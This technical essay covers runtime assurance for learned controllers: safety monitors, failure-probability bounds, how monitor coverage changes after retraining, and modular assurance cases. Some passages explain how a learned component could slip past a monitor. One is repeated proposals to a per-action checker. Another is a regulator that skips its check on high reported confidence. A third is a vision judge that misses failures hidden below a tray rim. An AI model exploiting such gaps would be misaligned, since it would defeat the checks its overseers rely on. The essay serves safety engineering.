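In the runs that Cofer presents, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, including at noon with a network trained only on afternoon images. The test shows that the regulator can contain a defect the team had chosen in advance. But the presentation gives no failure rate and no figures for how far the aircraft strayed, how many runs the team made or how often the aircraft stopped unnecessarily.

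Its most useful feature is that the three position monitors do not use learned perception. But if the measured sideways velocity is wrong by 0.05 m/s, an uncorrected GPS monitor will be wrong by 1.5 m after 30 seconds, which is Boeing's entire tolerance. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² causes the same error in the inertial monitor in about 17 seconds. The vision monitor can correct such drift, but fog or glare may affect both it and the network at the same time.

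*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) adds a choice between two learned networks. In simulation, one performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the camera lens, while the other was less sensitive to dirt. The regulator selects whichever network worked better in simulations of the current conditions, and uses a conventional fallback if neither is adequate. One example rule selects a network only after the image has been unclear for ten seconds. This prevents rapid switching, but an aircraft rolling at 5 m/s would travel 50 m in that time, so a separate check would have to protect it during the delay.

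### When two situations look alike

However good its monitors are, a regulator cannot use information that its sensors do not provide. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, turn this into a precise limit, alongside a theorem about replacing the learned component. Suppose that a car approaches an object that could be either an empty cardboard box or a concrete block. The car can safely drive on if the object is a box, but not if it is a block. Three quantities describe how well a regulator handles this:

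- *ᾱ* is a limit on the risk. If the object is a block, the probability that the regulator permits any unsafe action is at most *ᾱ*.
- *β* is a limit on unnecessary refusals. If the object is a box, the probability that the regulator does not permit the car to drive on is at most *β*.
- *δ* measures how well the sensors can distinguish the two objects. The probability of any given set of sensor readings differs by at most *δ* between them. If *δ* is 0, the objects produce identical readings, and if it is 1, the sensors may be able to distinguish them perfectly.

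The theorem states that

*ᾱ* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

When the object is a block, the regulator permits the car to drive on with probability at most *ᾱ*. Its decision depends on the sensor readings, so replacing the block with a box can raise that probability by at most *δ*. The regulator therefore permits the useful action with probability at most *ᾱ* + *δ*. But that probability must be at least 1 − *β*, which proves the inequality.

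If *δ* = 0.1 and *ᾱ* = 0.01, then *β* is at least 0.89. So when the object really is a harmless box, the regulator can let the car drive over it at most 11% of the time. Without better information, the regulator can permit the action more often only by accepting more risk. To permit it half the time, *ᾱ* would have to be at least 0.4.

Better sensing raises *δ*. For the regulator to permit the action 95% of the time with *ᾱ* still at 0.01, *δ* must be at least 0.94. Taking more measurements with the same sensor may be a slow way to reach that value. Wan and colleagues show that, for a standard model with independent, normally distributed noise, an upper bound on *δ* grows only with the square root of the number of measurements. If the bound is 0.1 for one measurement, reaching 0.94 takes at least 89 measurements. At ten measurements a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s would cover about 178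 m while taking them.

If the box and the block look identical to the camera, *δ* stays at zero no matter how many pictures the camera takes. A monitor that checks the same pictures cannot raise *δ* either, though it may use the information in them better. The car would need another kind of sensor, such as radar, which cardboard reflects only weakly.

Better sensing also helps when a distance is uncertain. Wan and colleagues' regulator permits only actions that are safe in every state consistent with its information. Suppose the car in the braking example is 60 m from the obstacle and the correction filter has *γ* = 0.5. If the measurement could be wrong by 10 m, the filter must use a distance of 50 m and require braking at 3.75 m/s². If it could be wrong by only 2 m, the filter requires 2.75 m/s². The more accurate sensor makes the ride smoother, but both sensors are equally safe if their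 error limits are correct.

Those limits must hold for all the measurements at the same time. If a regulator tracks 13 quantities, each with a 95% chance of being within its limits, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 are within their limits is 51%.

The theorem is hard to use for setting thresholds on a real road, because nobody can list every pair of situations that a camera might confuse or measure *δ* for each. A system with imperfect sensors can still be safe under the theorem. Engineers can sometimes rule out the dangerous situation in advance, for example by running a shuttle on a fenced track. The system can also choose an action that is safe in both situations, or switch to its fallback controller. The car could change lanes if the next one is clear, without finding out whether the object was a box. Similarly, if the taxiing aircraft is still far enough from the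 edge of the runway, the command to slow down is safe whether or not the network's estimate is right, and it gives the monitors more time to check the estimate.

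## Does the safety claim survive a change of the learned component?

Premise 5 of the safety argument is that the system stays safe whatever the learned component proposes. If that is false, the whole system must be tested again for each new version of the component.

Wan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, replacing the network cannot raise the upper limit on the system's risk. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) found that a simulated car crashed more often with a network that was safer on its own. This does not contradict the theorem, because the car's regulator did not meet its conditions.

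### The Littlewood–Rushby bound

An older result covers regulators simple enough that they may contain no dangerous faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) takes as its model the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of software, too many to plausibly claim that it has no faults. It was therefore required to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The other system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design is perfect.

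Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand. Let *p*_B be the probability that B is imperfect, which means that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The derivation has three steps:

1. The system is safe if A works or if B is perfect. It can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
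3. B either has a fault or doesn't, whatever demand comes next. If we already know *p*_A, discovering a fault in B does not change the probability that A fails on the next demand. The two events are therefore independent, and their probabilities multiply.

This gives

*P*(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the third step with two urns. One contains a ball for every possible demand, and the balls for demands on which A fails are black. The other contains a ball for every program that the developers of B might have written, and the balls for imperfect programs are black. The ball drawn from one urn does not affect which ball is drawn from the other.

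If *p*_A is 0.001 and *p*_B is, for illustration, 0.01, the bound is one failure in 100,000 demands. This bound averages a 99% chance that B is perfect and the system never fails with a 1% chance that the system fails on up to one demand in 1,000. A large fleet does not average out the risk, because every copy of the software would have the same fault. Over 100,000 demands, the fleet would have a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of up to about 100.

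If A is a neural network, retraining changes *p*_A but not *p*_B. Until someone tests the new version, *p*_A could be as high as 1, so the bound is only *p*_B, or 0.01. The evidence about the regulator still holds, but the claim of one failure in 100,000 needs a new estimate of *p*_A.

### Why two failure probabilities do not multiply

The bound multiplies a failure probability by the probability that a fault exists. The failure probabilities of two systems that both have faults do not multiply in this way because, as with redundant perception systems, some situations are hard for both. Suppose 1% of demands occur in fog, B fails on all of these and A on one in ten, and neither fails otherwise. B's failure probability is still 0.01 and A's is still 0.001, but the system fails on one demand in 1,000, which is a hundred times the product of those probabilities.

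In general, the probability that both fail is the product of their failure probabilities plus

Cov(*θ*_A, *θ*_B),

where *θ*_A and *θ*_B are the probabilities that each system fails on a particular demand. The covariance measures how far the two find the same demands difficult, and in this example it is 0.00099. Engineers rarely know its value. Retraining can also change it, since a new network may fail on different demands.

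The Littlewood–Rushby bound avoids the covariance only if B has a real chance of being perfect, meaning free of dangerous failures, though it can have minor faults. If B fails dangerously even once in its final tests, engineers have to abandon the claim and replace B. A regulator that depends on learned perception will usually have known failures from the start, which makes *p*_B equal to 1 and reduces the bound to *p*_A.

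### Uncertainty about the two numbers

Nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and doubts about one can raise doubts about the other. If A fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and the same misunderstanding could affect B. Suppose they are equally likely to have understood the requirements well, with *p*_A = 0.0001 and *p*_B = 0.001, or badly, with *p*_A = 0.0019 and *p*_B = 0.019. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of *p*_A × *p*_B is 0.000018, almost twice the earlier bound.

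Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability *C* that A and B share a fault, such as a wrong requirement. They assume that the system always fails if such a fault exists, so the bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B.

The suggested value of *C* is 10⁻⁵, which is also the recommended limit for claims about shared faults in British civil nuclear systems. With the earlier values, this roughly doubles the bound to two failures in 100,000 demands. If engineers reduced both *p*_A and *p*_B to 0.0001, the product would be one in 100 million, but the bound would still be about one in 100,000. Improving the network further would hardly increase the safety that engineers can claim.

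An assessor can also express the uncertainty as levels of confidence. Littlewood and Rushby cite a later result that lets assessors "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

Testing provides surprisingly little support for a claim of perfection, because a perfect system and one that fails extremely rarely both pass. Under the most pessimistic assumptions that Zhao and colleagues considered, even an endless series of successful tests would add no confidence in perfection. They therefore require B only to be "quasi-perfect", with a failure probability below some tiny value *ε*. If *p*_B is now the probability that B falls short of this standard, the bound is

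*ε*(1 − *p*_B) + *p*_A × *p*_B.

If *ε* is one in a million and the other values are the same as before, the bound rises only from 10 to 11 failures per million demands.

### Unneeded interventions

A shutdown system waits for a demand, but the regulator of a car or an aircraft works continuously. For such monitored systems, Littlewood and Rushby replace *p*_A with a rate, *f*_A, at which the main component fails. They also add the risk that the regulator intervenes when nothing is wrong. The total risk per hour is at most

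*c*_miss(*M*_miss + *f*_A × *p*_miss) + *c*_false(*M*_false + *f*_B × *p*_false).

The first half covers failures that the regulator misses. Here *c*_miss is the cost of each missed failure, *p*_miss is the probability that the regulator has a fault that makes it miss them, and *M*_miss allows for parts that the regulator shares with the main component, such as sensors. The second half covers unneeded interventions in the same way, where *f*_B is the rate at which a faulty regulator makes them.

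American Airlines Flight 903 shows how high *c*_false can be. In May 1997, while its pilots were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls, the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees a second. The roll rates were real, but the designers of a monitor had classed such rates as implausible, so the monitor treated the data as faulty and triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' instrument displays. The monitor worked as specified, so even a proof that it was perfect would not have prevented the reset.

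Attempts to avoid false alarms can also disable a regulator. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them was still classed as healthy, even though its commands could not reach the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that this rule existed to prevent false alarms. They would instead monitor how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

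### Why coverage depends on the controller

Few regulators for self-driving cars could claim to be perfect, so engineers measure their coverage instead. If a regulator averts 95% of hazards, it seems natural to calculate

accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

and, after retraining, to measure only the new hazard rate. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, explain why this is a mistake. Coverage depends on which errors the main component makes, so a regulator has no coverage of its own.

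In a simplified version of their example, a program calculates sin(*x*) and a checker raises an alarm if the result is above 1. If the program's only fault makes it return 1.2 for some inputs, the checker catches every error and its coverage is 100%. Suppose a programmer fixes this fault but introduces another, which makes the program return 0.4 when the correct answer is 0.9. The unchanged checker now misses every error, so its coverage falls to zero.

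Popov and Strigini show that a change to the main component is certain to help the whole system only if it corrects some errors and introduces none. A programmer who fixes one line may be able to argue that the fix meets this condition. Retraining can alter a network's response to any input, so it offers no such assurance.

In an invented example, a car's old network creates 100 hazards a year and the regulator averts 95% of them, which leaves 5 accidents. A new network creates only 20 hazards a year, but they are harder to handle, so the regulator averts 60% of them, which leaves 8 accidents. Replacing the network therefore makes the car more dangerous, even though the new network is much safer on its own.

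### The simulated car

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in a driving simulator. They saved a neural network at five stages of its training and gave every version the same regulator. The regulator ran conventional software, used a lidar sensor that the network did not use, and braked if an obstacle ahead was too close for the car's speed.

Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. Each scenario ran first without the regulator, until the car crashed or reached its destination. It then ran again with the same actions and the regulator on, but the regulator could brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car enough that it never met the hazard.

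The comparison between versions 2 and 5 is the most revealing.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without regulator | Coverage | Crashes per km with regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

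At every level of traffic, version 5 was safer than version 2 when neither had the regulator, but more dangerous when both did. With the regulator, the car running version 5 crashed 0.174 times per kilometre on average. Engineers who measured coverage with version 2 and assumed that it stayed the same would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

The fall in coverage is far too large to be chance. The evidence that the whole car became more dangerous is weaker. Each version drove 600 scenarios at each level of traffic and could crash at most once per scenario, so the 4% increase in crashes in normal traffic could easily be chance. Training also helped overall, since the supervised car crashed less with version 5 than with version 1 at every level of traffic.

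Terrosi and colleagues do not claim that their numbers apply to real cars. Even their best network crashed about once every three kilometres in normal traffic, and they followed only one course of training. Their method also excluded accidents caused by the regulator braking unnecessarily. This omission may matter, because with twice as many vehicles the rate of false alarms doubled between versions 1 and 5. But one example is enough to show that a safety case cannot assume that coverage will stay the same.

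The experiment is consistent with the Littlewood–Rushby bound. A regulator that misses at least about a quarter of crashes is certainly imperfect, so *p*_B is 1 and the bound equals the crash rate of the network alone. The supervised car stayed below that rate in every test.

### When falling coverage does no harm

Coverage can also fall while the whole system becomes much safer. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to place a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, judged from a camera picture whether each attempt had succeeded. They kept this model fixed and did not train the robot on its verdicts, so the robot could not have learned to exploit its errors.

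They concentrated on failures in which the robot never let go of the cube. The gap under the cube was easy to see when the robot held it above the tray's rim, but the rim could hide the gap from the camera when the cube was held below it. In a separate test, the judge wrongly accepted 148 of 160 cubes held below the rim and none of 160 held above it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
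| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts in which the robot kept hold of the cube | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of those failures that the judge missed | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Missed failures as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

Training removed most of these failures, but a larger share of the remaining ones were below the rim, so the judge missed a higher proportion of them. Even if it had missed every remaining failure, missed failures would have made up only 1.8% of attempts, compared with 5.0% before training.

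This suggests a check for a retrained component. If the new version creates hazards less often than the old supervised system had accidents, the new supervised system will have fewer accidents even if coverage falls to zero, provided that the regulator's own interventions cause none. The robot arm passes. Version 5 of the simulated car fails, because in normal traffic it crashed 0.29 times per kilometre without the regulator, compared with 0.12 for the supervised version 2. A new system that fails the check may still be no worse than the old one, but engineers have to measure coverage again to find out.

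### Repeated proposals

Wan and colleagues ask what a regulator would have to do for its guarantee to hold with any learned component. They begin with a common design that does not work. The regulator tests one proposed action at a time and has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe action. If it rejects the proposal, the learned component tries again.

Suppose that every proposal is unsafe and that the regulator's errors are independent. The chance that it approves at least one of *k* proposals is

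1 − 0.95^*k*,

which is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. The learned component does not have to be trying to defeat the regulator, since many planners routinely generate several candidates or retry after a rejection. The size of the effect depends on how the errors are related. If the regulator makes the same error on every proposal, the risk stays at 5%, but if its errors never coincide, 20 tries are enough to make an approval certain.

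Retraining can expose this flaw. A regulator might pass all its tests with a network that makes one proposal per step, then fail with a retrained version that makes 50.

### Certifying the whole set

The regulator can fix this by working out the whole set of permitted actions and certifying that set, instead of testing each proposal. In the braking example, the filter with *γ* = 0.5 permits a car travelling at 20 m/s, 60 m from the obstacle, any deceleration from 2.5 m/s² up to the limit of the brakes. If the set is correct, the regulator will not approve an unsafe proposal, however many proposals the network makes.

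An action is unsafe here if it would break a constraint or leave the fallback unable to recover. Let *ᾱ*_*t* be an upper limit on the probability that the set at step *t* contains an unsafe action. The first part of Wan and colleagues' theorem states that the maximum probability, over all learned components, that the system carries out an unsafe proposal equals the probability that the set contains an unsafe action. The system carries out only proposals in the set, so no component can exceed this probability, and a component with access to the true state could reach it by proposing an unsafe action whenever the set contained one.

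The second part covers a whole run of the system and needs two main assumptions:

- **No bypass.** The system carries out a proposal only if it is in the permitted set, and otherwise switches to the fallback. The learned component has no other route to the actuators.
- **A certified fallback.** Engineers have shown in advance that the system stays safe if every proposal it carries out is safe, and if the fallback takes over only when all the earlier permitted sets were correct. The probability that this guarantee fails is at most *η*, whatever the learned component does.

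The probability that the system ever leaves its envelope is then at most

Σ*ᾱ*_*t* + *η*.

The system can leave its envelope only if the fallback's guarantee fails or at least one of the permitted sets is wrong, and adding the probabilities of these events gives the bound. The formula has no term for the learned component, so engineers can replace it, even during a run, without changing the bound. A worse component only makes the system reject more proposals and use the fallback more often.

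The no-bypass assumption also rules out some designs that look harmless, such as a regulator that skips its check when the network reports high confidence. A retrained network that always reported high confidence would bypass that regulator completely. But a regulator can safely use the network's suggestions to narrow the permitted set, because removing actions from a correct set cannot make it unsafe.

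### What the bound requires

If each permitted set has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and the regulator takes ten steps a second, the sum reaches 3.6% after an hour, or 36,000 steps. Using this sum to meet the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours would require an error probability of about 3 in 100 trillion per step.

Wan and colleagues' method avoids adding up a risk for every step. Engineers can specify error limits for the system's estimate of its own state and show that all of them hold for the whole hour except with probability Γ. If the regulator uses a fixed calculation to permit only actions that are safe in every state within those limits, the bound becomes Γ + *η*. A position error that lasts for 1,000 steps counts once instead of 1,000 times.

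Either way, the error probabilities must hold for every situation that any learned component could bring about. Data from the old network may not show this, just as a conformal margin based on one controller's data may not hold for another. Suppose that a car's sensors are less accurate close to walls, and that the old network always kept its distance. Engineers could measure an error rate of one in a million with the old network, then find a much higher rate with a new network that drives near walls. The objection of Terrosi and colleagues then applies again, because the measured rate depended on where the old network drove the car.

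Wan and colleagues note that limits on sensor noise remain valid for any network if they hold however the car moves. The theorem therefore lets us assess the sensors instead of the network, which is easier for a GPS receiver than for a camera that has to recognise pedestrians. If the sensors cannot distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones, the regulator can keep the risk low only by refusing useful actions.

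The theorem also covers only one regulator on one channel to the actuators. Wan and colleagues note that a system with several regulators on separate channels would need a new analysis. A car with separate regulators for steering and braking might be such a system, since whether a steering action is safe can depend on how hard the car is braking.

### What to test again after retraining

Whether a claim survives retraining depends mainly on whether engineers proved it for any learned component or measured it with a particular one.

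| Claim | After retraining |
|---|---|
| The fallback can keep the system within the recoverable set | Survives, because the proof concerns only the fallback and the machinery |
| The permitted set contains no unsafe actions | Survives if it holds for every state the system could reach; needs new tests if engineers measured it with the old version |
| No command can bypass the regulator | Survives if the new version runs behind the same isolation; needs a new check if it has new outputs or permissions |
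| The regulator averts a certain share of hazards | Needs new tests |
| Accidents, unneeded interventions and failed missions are rare enough | Needs new tests |
| The system rarely causes harms that the envelope omits | Needs new tests |

A learned certificate can also tie the regulator to a particular network. *Recoverability* proofs based on full braking do not involve the network, but a barrier function trained alongside one controller may not hold for another. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that checks for evidence against such a function while the system runs. The monitor's results depend on the controller and the function together, and the researchers retrained both in one test system.

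A new coverage test takes more driving as the network improves, because hazards occur less often. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 95%, a regulator has to avert 59 hazards in a row. If the new network creates one hazard every 10,000 km, the test takes 590,000 km of driving. A network ten times safer would need 5.9 million km.

Engineers can save time by creating hazards deliberately and measuring coverage separately for each type, but they must then weight each result by that type's share of the new network's hazards. Suppose coverage is 100% in dry weather and 50% in rain, and it rains on 10% of journeys. Weighting by journeys gives 95%, but if half of the new network's hazards occur in rain, the true coverage is 75%. Popov and Strigini warn that the error can go in either direction, so the wrong weighting cannot be relied on as a cautious estimate.

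The types themselves may also be too broad. The judge studied by Guan and colleagues missed no failures in the tray task on an earlier set of test images from the same camera, because every image of that kind of failure showed the robot holding the cube above the rim. They recommend keeping test cases close to the boundary between success and failure, and reporting missed failures both as a share of all failures and as a share of all attempts.

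A change to the machine can invalidate even the claims that survive retraining. In the simulations of *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026), a shield that still used the old values for braking force and mass allowed collisions, mainly when the brakes were weaker or the mass was higher. Correcting those values eliminated the collisions, although the shield intervened more often when the brakes were weaker. A regulator set for a dry road fails on a wet one for the same reason, even if nobody has changed the network.

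## Assurance cases built from modules

After engineers retrain a network or change a supplier, they must find out which parts of the safety argument still hold. This is difficult if the argument is one long document in which any step may rely on any other. A modular assurance case splits the argument into parts that different people can write, check and replace separately, and records how the parts depend on one another.

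### The parts of a modular case

Suppose that an outside supplier makes the brakes in the braking example. The supplier's module has five parts:

- The claim is the statement that the module has to support, such as "full braking slows the car at 5 m/s² or more".
- The evidence might be measurements from a test track.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example why tests on ten cars justify a conclusion about every car of that model.
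- The context describes the circumstances in which to judge the argument, including the car's weight and its intended use.
- The public interface contains the claim and the assumptions behind it, such as a dry road. Other teams can rely on the interface without reading the rest of the module, so the supplier can keep its design secret.

The whole case also needs an integration argument, which shows that the modules' claims together support the claim about the car. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe how a manufacturer can build its case on its suppliers' cases, provided that each component's guarantees match the other components' demands.

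### Contracts and refinement

An assume-guarantee contract makes the public interface precise. It consists of a list of assumptions and a guarantee, and a component satisfies it if the guarantee is true whenever all the assumptions are. The brakes' contract assumes a dry road and guarantees a deceleration of at least 5 m/s², so the brakes could fail completely on a wet road without violating it.

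Engineers connect contracts through refinement. Statement P refines statement Q if Q must be true whenever P is. For example, "the distance error is at most 2 m" refines "the distance error is at most 3 m". A contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. The supplier could therefore substitute brakes that deliver 6 m/s² on any dry road, but not brakes that deliver 6 m/s² only when warm, because those need an extra assumption.

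The integration argument has to show that the component contracts together imply the system contract, meaning that any car built from components that satisfy their contracts also satisfies the car's contract.

### The braking example as four contracts

The car needs at least these four contracts:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Distance sensor | clear air | an error of at most 2 m |
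| Brakes | dry road | full braking of at least 5 m/s² |
| Motor control | nothing | acceleration of at most 3 m/s² |
| Decision module | sensor readings arrive on time | a decision every 0.1 s, and full braking once the measured distance is below the trigger distance |

The contract for the car assumes a dry road, clear air, a speed of 20 m/s and a stationary obstacle that the sensor detects from beyond the trigger distance. It guarantees that the car does not hit the obstacle.

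In the worst case, the sensor reads 2 m too far and the car accelerates at 3 m/s² until the next decision. The four contracts imply the contract for the car if the trigger distance is at least

2 + 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² + 20.3²/(2 × 5) = 45.2 m.

This is the 43.2 m calculated earlier for a switching regulator, plus 2 m for the sensor. Engineers can use the same formula to calculate the effect of replacing a component.

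| New guarantee | Trigger distance needed |
|---|---|
| Distance error of at most 3 m | 46.2 m |
| Braking of at least 6 m/s² | 38.4 m |
| Braking of at least 4 m/s² | 55.5 m |
| Acceleration of at most 6 m/s² | 46.5 m |
| A decision every 0.2 s | 48.5 m |

The stronger brakes need no other change, because the old trigger distance of 45.2 m is more than enough for them. With the weaker brakes, a car that kept that distance could hit the obstacle at 9.1 m/s. The sensor and motor control modules remain valid, but engineers have to change the trigger distance and redo the integration argument. They may also need a new sensor, since a range of 50 m was enough for the old brakes but cannot support a trigger distance of 55.5 m.

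The planner is the learned component in this car. If it is replaced, the trigger distance stays at 45.2 m only as long as the acceleration limit still holds, so the table assigns that limit to the motor control rather than the planner.

### Combining proofs, tests and suppliers' guarantees

Contracts also let engineers use different kinds of evidence for different parts of a system. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a simulated emergency brake that keeps a car from hitting the one in front. One contract limits the error in the measured distance. Another requires the controller to brake fully when the distance falls below a danger threshold, and a third states how much full braking slows the car.

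The measured distance is the median of three readings, from a radar, a laser and a learned camera system. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer does so if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. If the radar and the laser are both accurate to within 2 m, the median is too, because it can be more than 2 m too high only if at least two readings are, and the same holds for too low. The researchers can therefore prove the distance contract for wide vehicles when there is no rain or snow, whatever the camera's reading, and use their tests for other conditions.

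Suppose the proof covers 80% of driving. If 299 random tests of the whole system succeed, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 1% of cases. If they instead run all 299 tests in the other 20% of conditions and all succeed, they can be equally confident that the failure rate is below 1% there and below 0.2% overall. Vin and colleagues report that their method gave stronger guarantees than whole-system testing with the same amount of computing, for both the emergency brake and a drone. The result depends on the manufacturers' guarantees being true and on the simulator resembling real roads.

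Conventional software allows stronger evidence. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) presents machine-checked proofs that 259 functions in C programs use memory safely under stated assumptions. People still had to check whether the contracts expressed what the software was supposed to do, which took an estimated 10 minutes to 8 hours per case.

### Mirroring the system's architecture

Four contracts are easy to keep track of, but a real vehicle may have hundreds. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024), in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, propose a way to organise them. Both work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and other industrial systems. They give four rules of thumb:

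1. Use arguments only for argumentation, and put project plans and system diagrams elsewhere.
2. Build the argument around established methods. A brake module can cite a standard test and explain why it is suitable, without describing the whole test.
3. Enclose complexity in modules that people can assure separately.
4. Make the structure of the assurance case mirror the structure of the system.

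The method has three steps. Engineers first write a contract for the system and one for each component, and map the statements that each assumption depends on. They then write one module for each contract to argue from its assumptions to its guarantee. Finally, they write one module for each dependency to show that the assumption follows from the statement it relies on. These dependency modules make up the integration argument.

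In the worked example, a system has three components, C₁, C₂ and C₃. The system relies on a guarantee from C₃, which relies on C₂, which relies on C₁. C₂ also relies on an assumption the system makes about its surroundings. The case therefore has eight modules, four for the contracts and four for the dependencies.

The system relies on C₃, C₃ relies on C₂, and C₂ relies on one of the system's assumptions. The reasoning is not circular, because C₂ does not rely on the system's guarantee. In the car, the brakes may rely on the assumption that the road is dry, but not on the claim that the car will avoid the obstacle.

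In an earlier method by Nešić and colleagues, a component's guarantee directly supports the system's guarantee. McGeorge and Glomsrud made one change, which was to put an assumption between the two. The car's module then assumes only that something brakes at 5 m/s², and a separate module shows that a particular supplier's brakes do so. If the manufacturer changes supplier, it can leave the car's module unchanged, whereas under the earlier method it would have to re-examine the car's whole argument.

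The map of dependencies also shows how far a change spreads. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which applies contracts to AI agents, gives the example of a payment provider that changes its access policy. Engineers can follow the links from that policy to every contract whose proof relies on it.

The method organises contracts but cannot show whether they are complete. *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design* (Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, uses a hazard analysis to look for missing assumptions. The ferry must keep a minimum distance from obstacles by changing its speed along a fixed route. A motion planner chooses the ferry's next position and speed, and a positioning system moves the ferry there. The researchers list the ways the planner's commands could be unsafe, such as excessive speed or no command at all, and trace the causes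 of each. Every cause outside the planner becomes an assumption in its contract. This produced four assumptions: someone has set a valid route and safe distance, the planner receives accurate data about obstacles, it receives accurate data about the ferry, and the positioning system carries out its commands accurately.

The contracts specify accuracy only as "within a minimum (agreed) accuracy", without giving numbers. Each team can see from them what it has to discuss with the others, but nobody can do a calculation like the one for the car until the teams agree on the figures.

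### Assessing risk one contract at a time

The ferry project first tried to build a single assurance case. McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) explain in *A modular risk concept for complex systems* that this was impractical because the argument needed too many steps and dependencies, and because the companies involved did not necessarily want to disclose all their details to each other. The paper's alternative uses the same modules to look for risks and to argue that the system is safe.

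In this approach, assessors treat uncertainty as the source of risk. If everyone could be certain that every contract and dependency held, and that the contracts covered the right things, no risk would remain. For each contract, assessors therefore ask whether the guarantee could fail even when every assumption is true. For example, the brakes might deliver less than 5 m/s² of deceleration on a dry road when the pads are worn.

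For each dependency, assessors ask whether an assumption could be false even though the statement it relies on is true. Suppose the sensor supplier guarantees an error of at most 2 m but measures distance from the sensor on the roof, 2 m behind the front bumper, while the decision module needs the distance from the bumper. The supplier has met its guarantee, so checking only the components would not reveal the problem. But the distance the module uses could be 4 m too high, so the trigger distance should be 47.2 m.

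Assessors can start with whichever contract worries them most. On the ferry, they started with the navigation components, because the positioning system was already assured and had a good record. Assessors can also include requirements from outside the vehicle. If a city requires robotaxis to stay out of the way of emergency services, that becomes another guarantee in the robotaxi's contract.

The 2025 concept also abandons safety integrity levels. Many standards assign a system one of these levels according to how dangerous a failure would be, and prescribe safety measures for each level. McGeorge and Glomsrud object that the prescriptions come from past experience, which may not apply to new technology. Adler and Klaes add that the measures prescribed for software suit conventional programs, not machine learning. Both pairs would instead have assessors judge directly whether each argument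 is strong enough.

This is a reasonable response to standards that do not fit, but it makes the result depend more on the assessors. McGeorge and Glomsrud want the argument to be objective as well as strong, and they warn about conflicts of interest and outdated habits. They support the whole approach with their own experience in industry, and don't compare the errors or costs of modular cases with those of conventional ones.

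### Components assured before their system exists

A company that sells distance sensors may not know which vehicles will use them. It can still write an assurance case by making assumptions about the future vehicle. The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, calls this "out of context" development, and Glomsrud and colleagues use the same term. The manufacturer that buys the sensor then has to show that its vehicle meets the assumptions.

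A component may depend on assumptions that no other component can guarantee. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. The camera works only if the workers' body heat is visible through their clothes, and no other part of the machine can ensure that. The assumption therefore has to become a restriction on use, such as a rule about what workers may wear. If the factory's managers never see the rule, the camera can satisfy its contract and still miss someone in a thick winter coat.

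### Certificates checked at runtime

Sometimes nobody knows the complete system until it is in use. A farmer can connect a tractor to equipment from another manufacturer, and the equipment may then control the tractor's speed and steering. There are too many combinations of tractors, equipment and sensors to analyse them all in advance.

Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021), in *WAP*, propose conditional safety certificates for such systems. Safety experts or authorised bodies check the argument for each machine beforehand and issue a certificate with several versions of its guarantee, each with its own demands. When the machines connect, their software compares the guarantees with the demands to determine which versions apply. Some demands require a yes-or-no check at runtime, such as whether the temperature is within limits.

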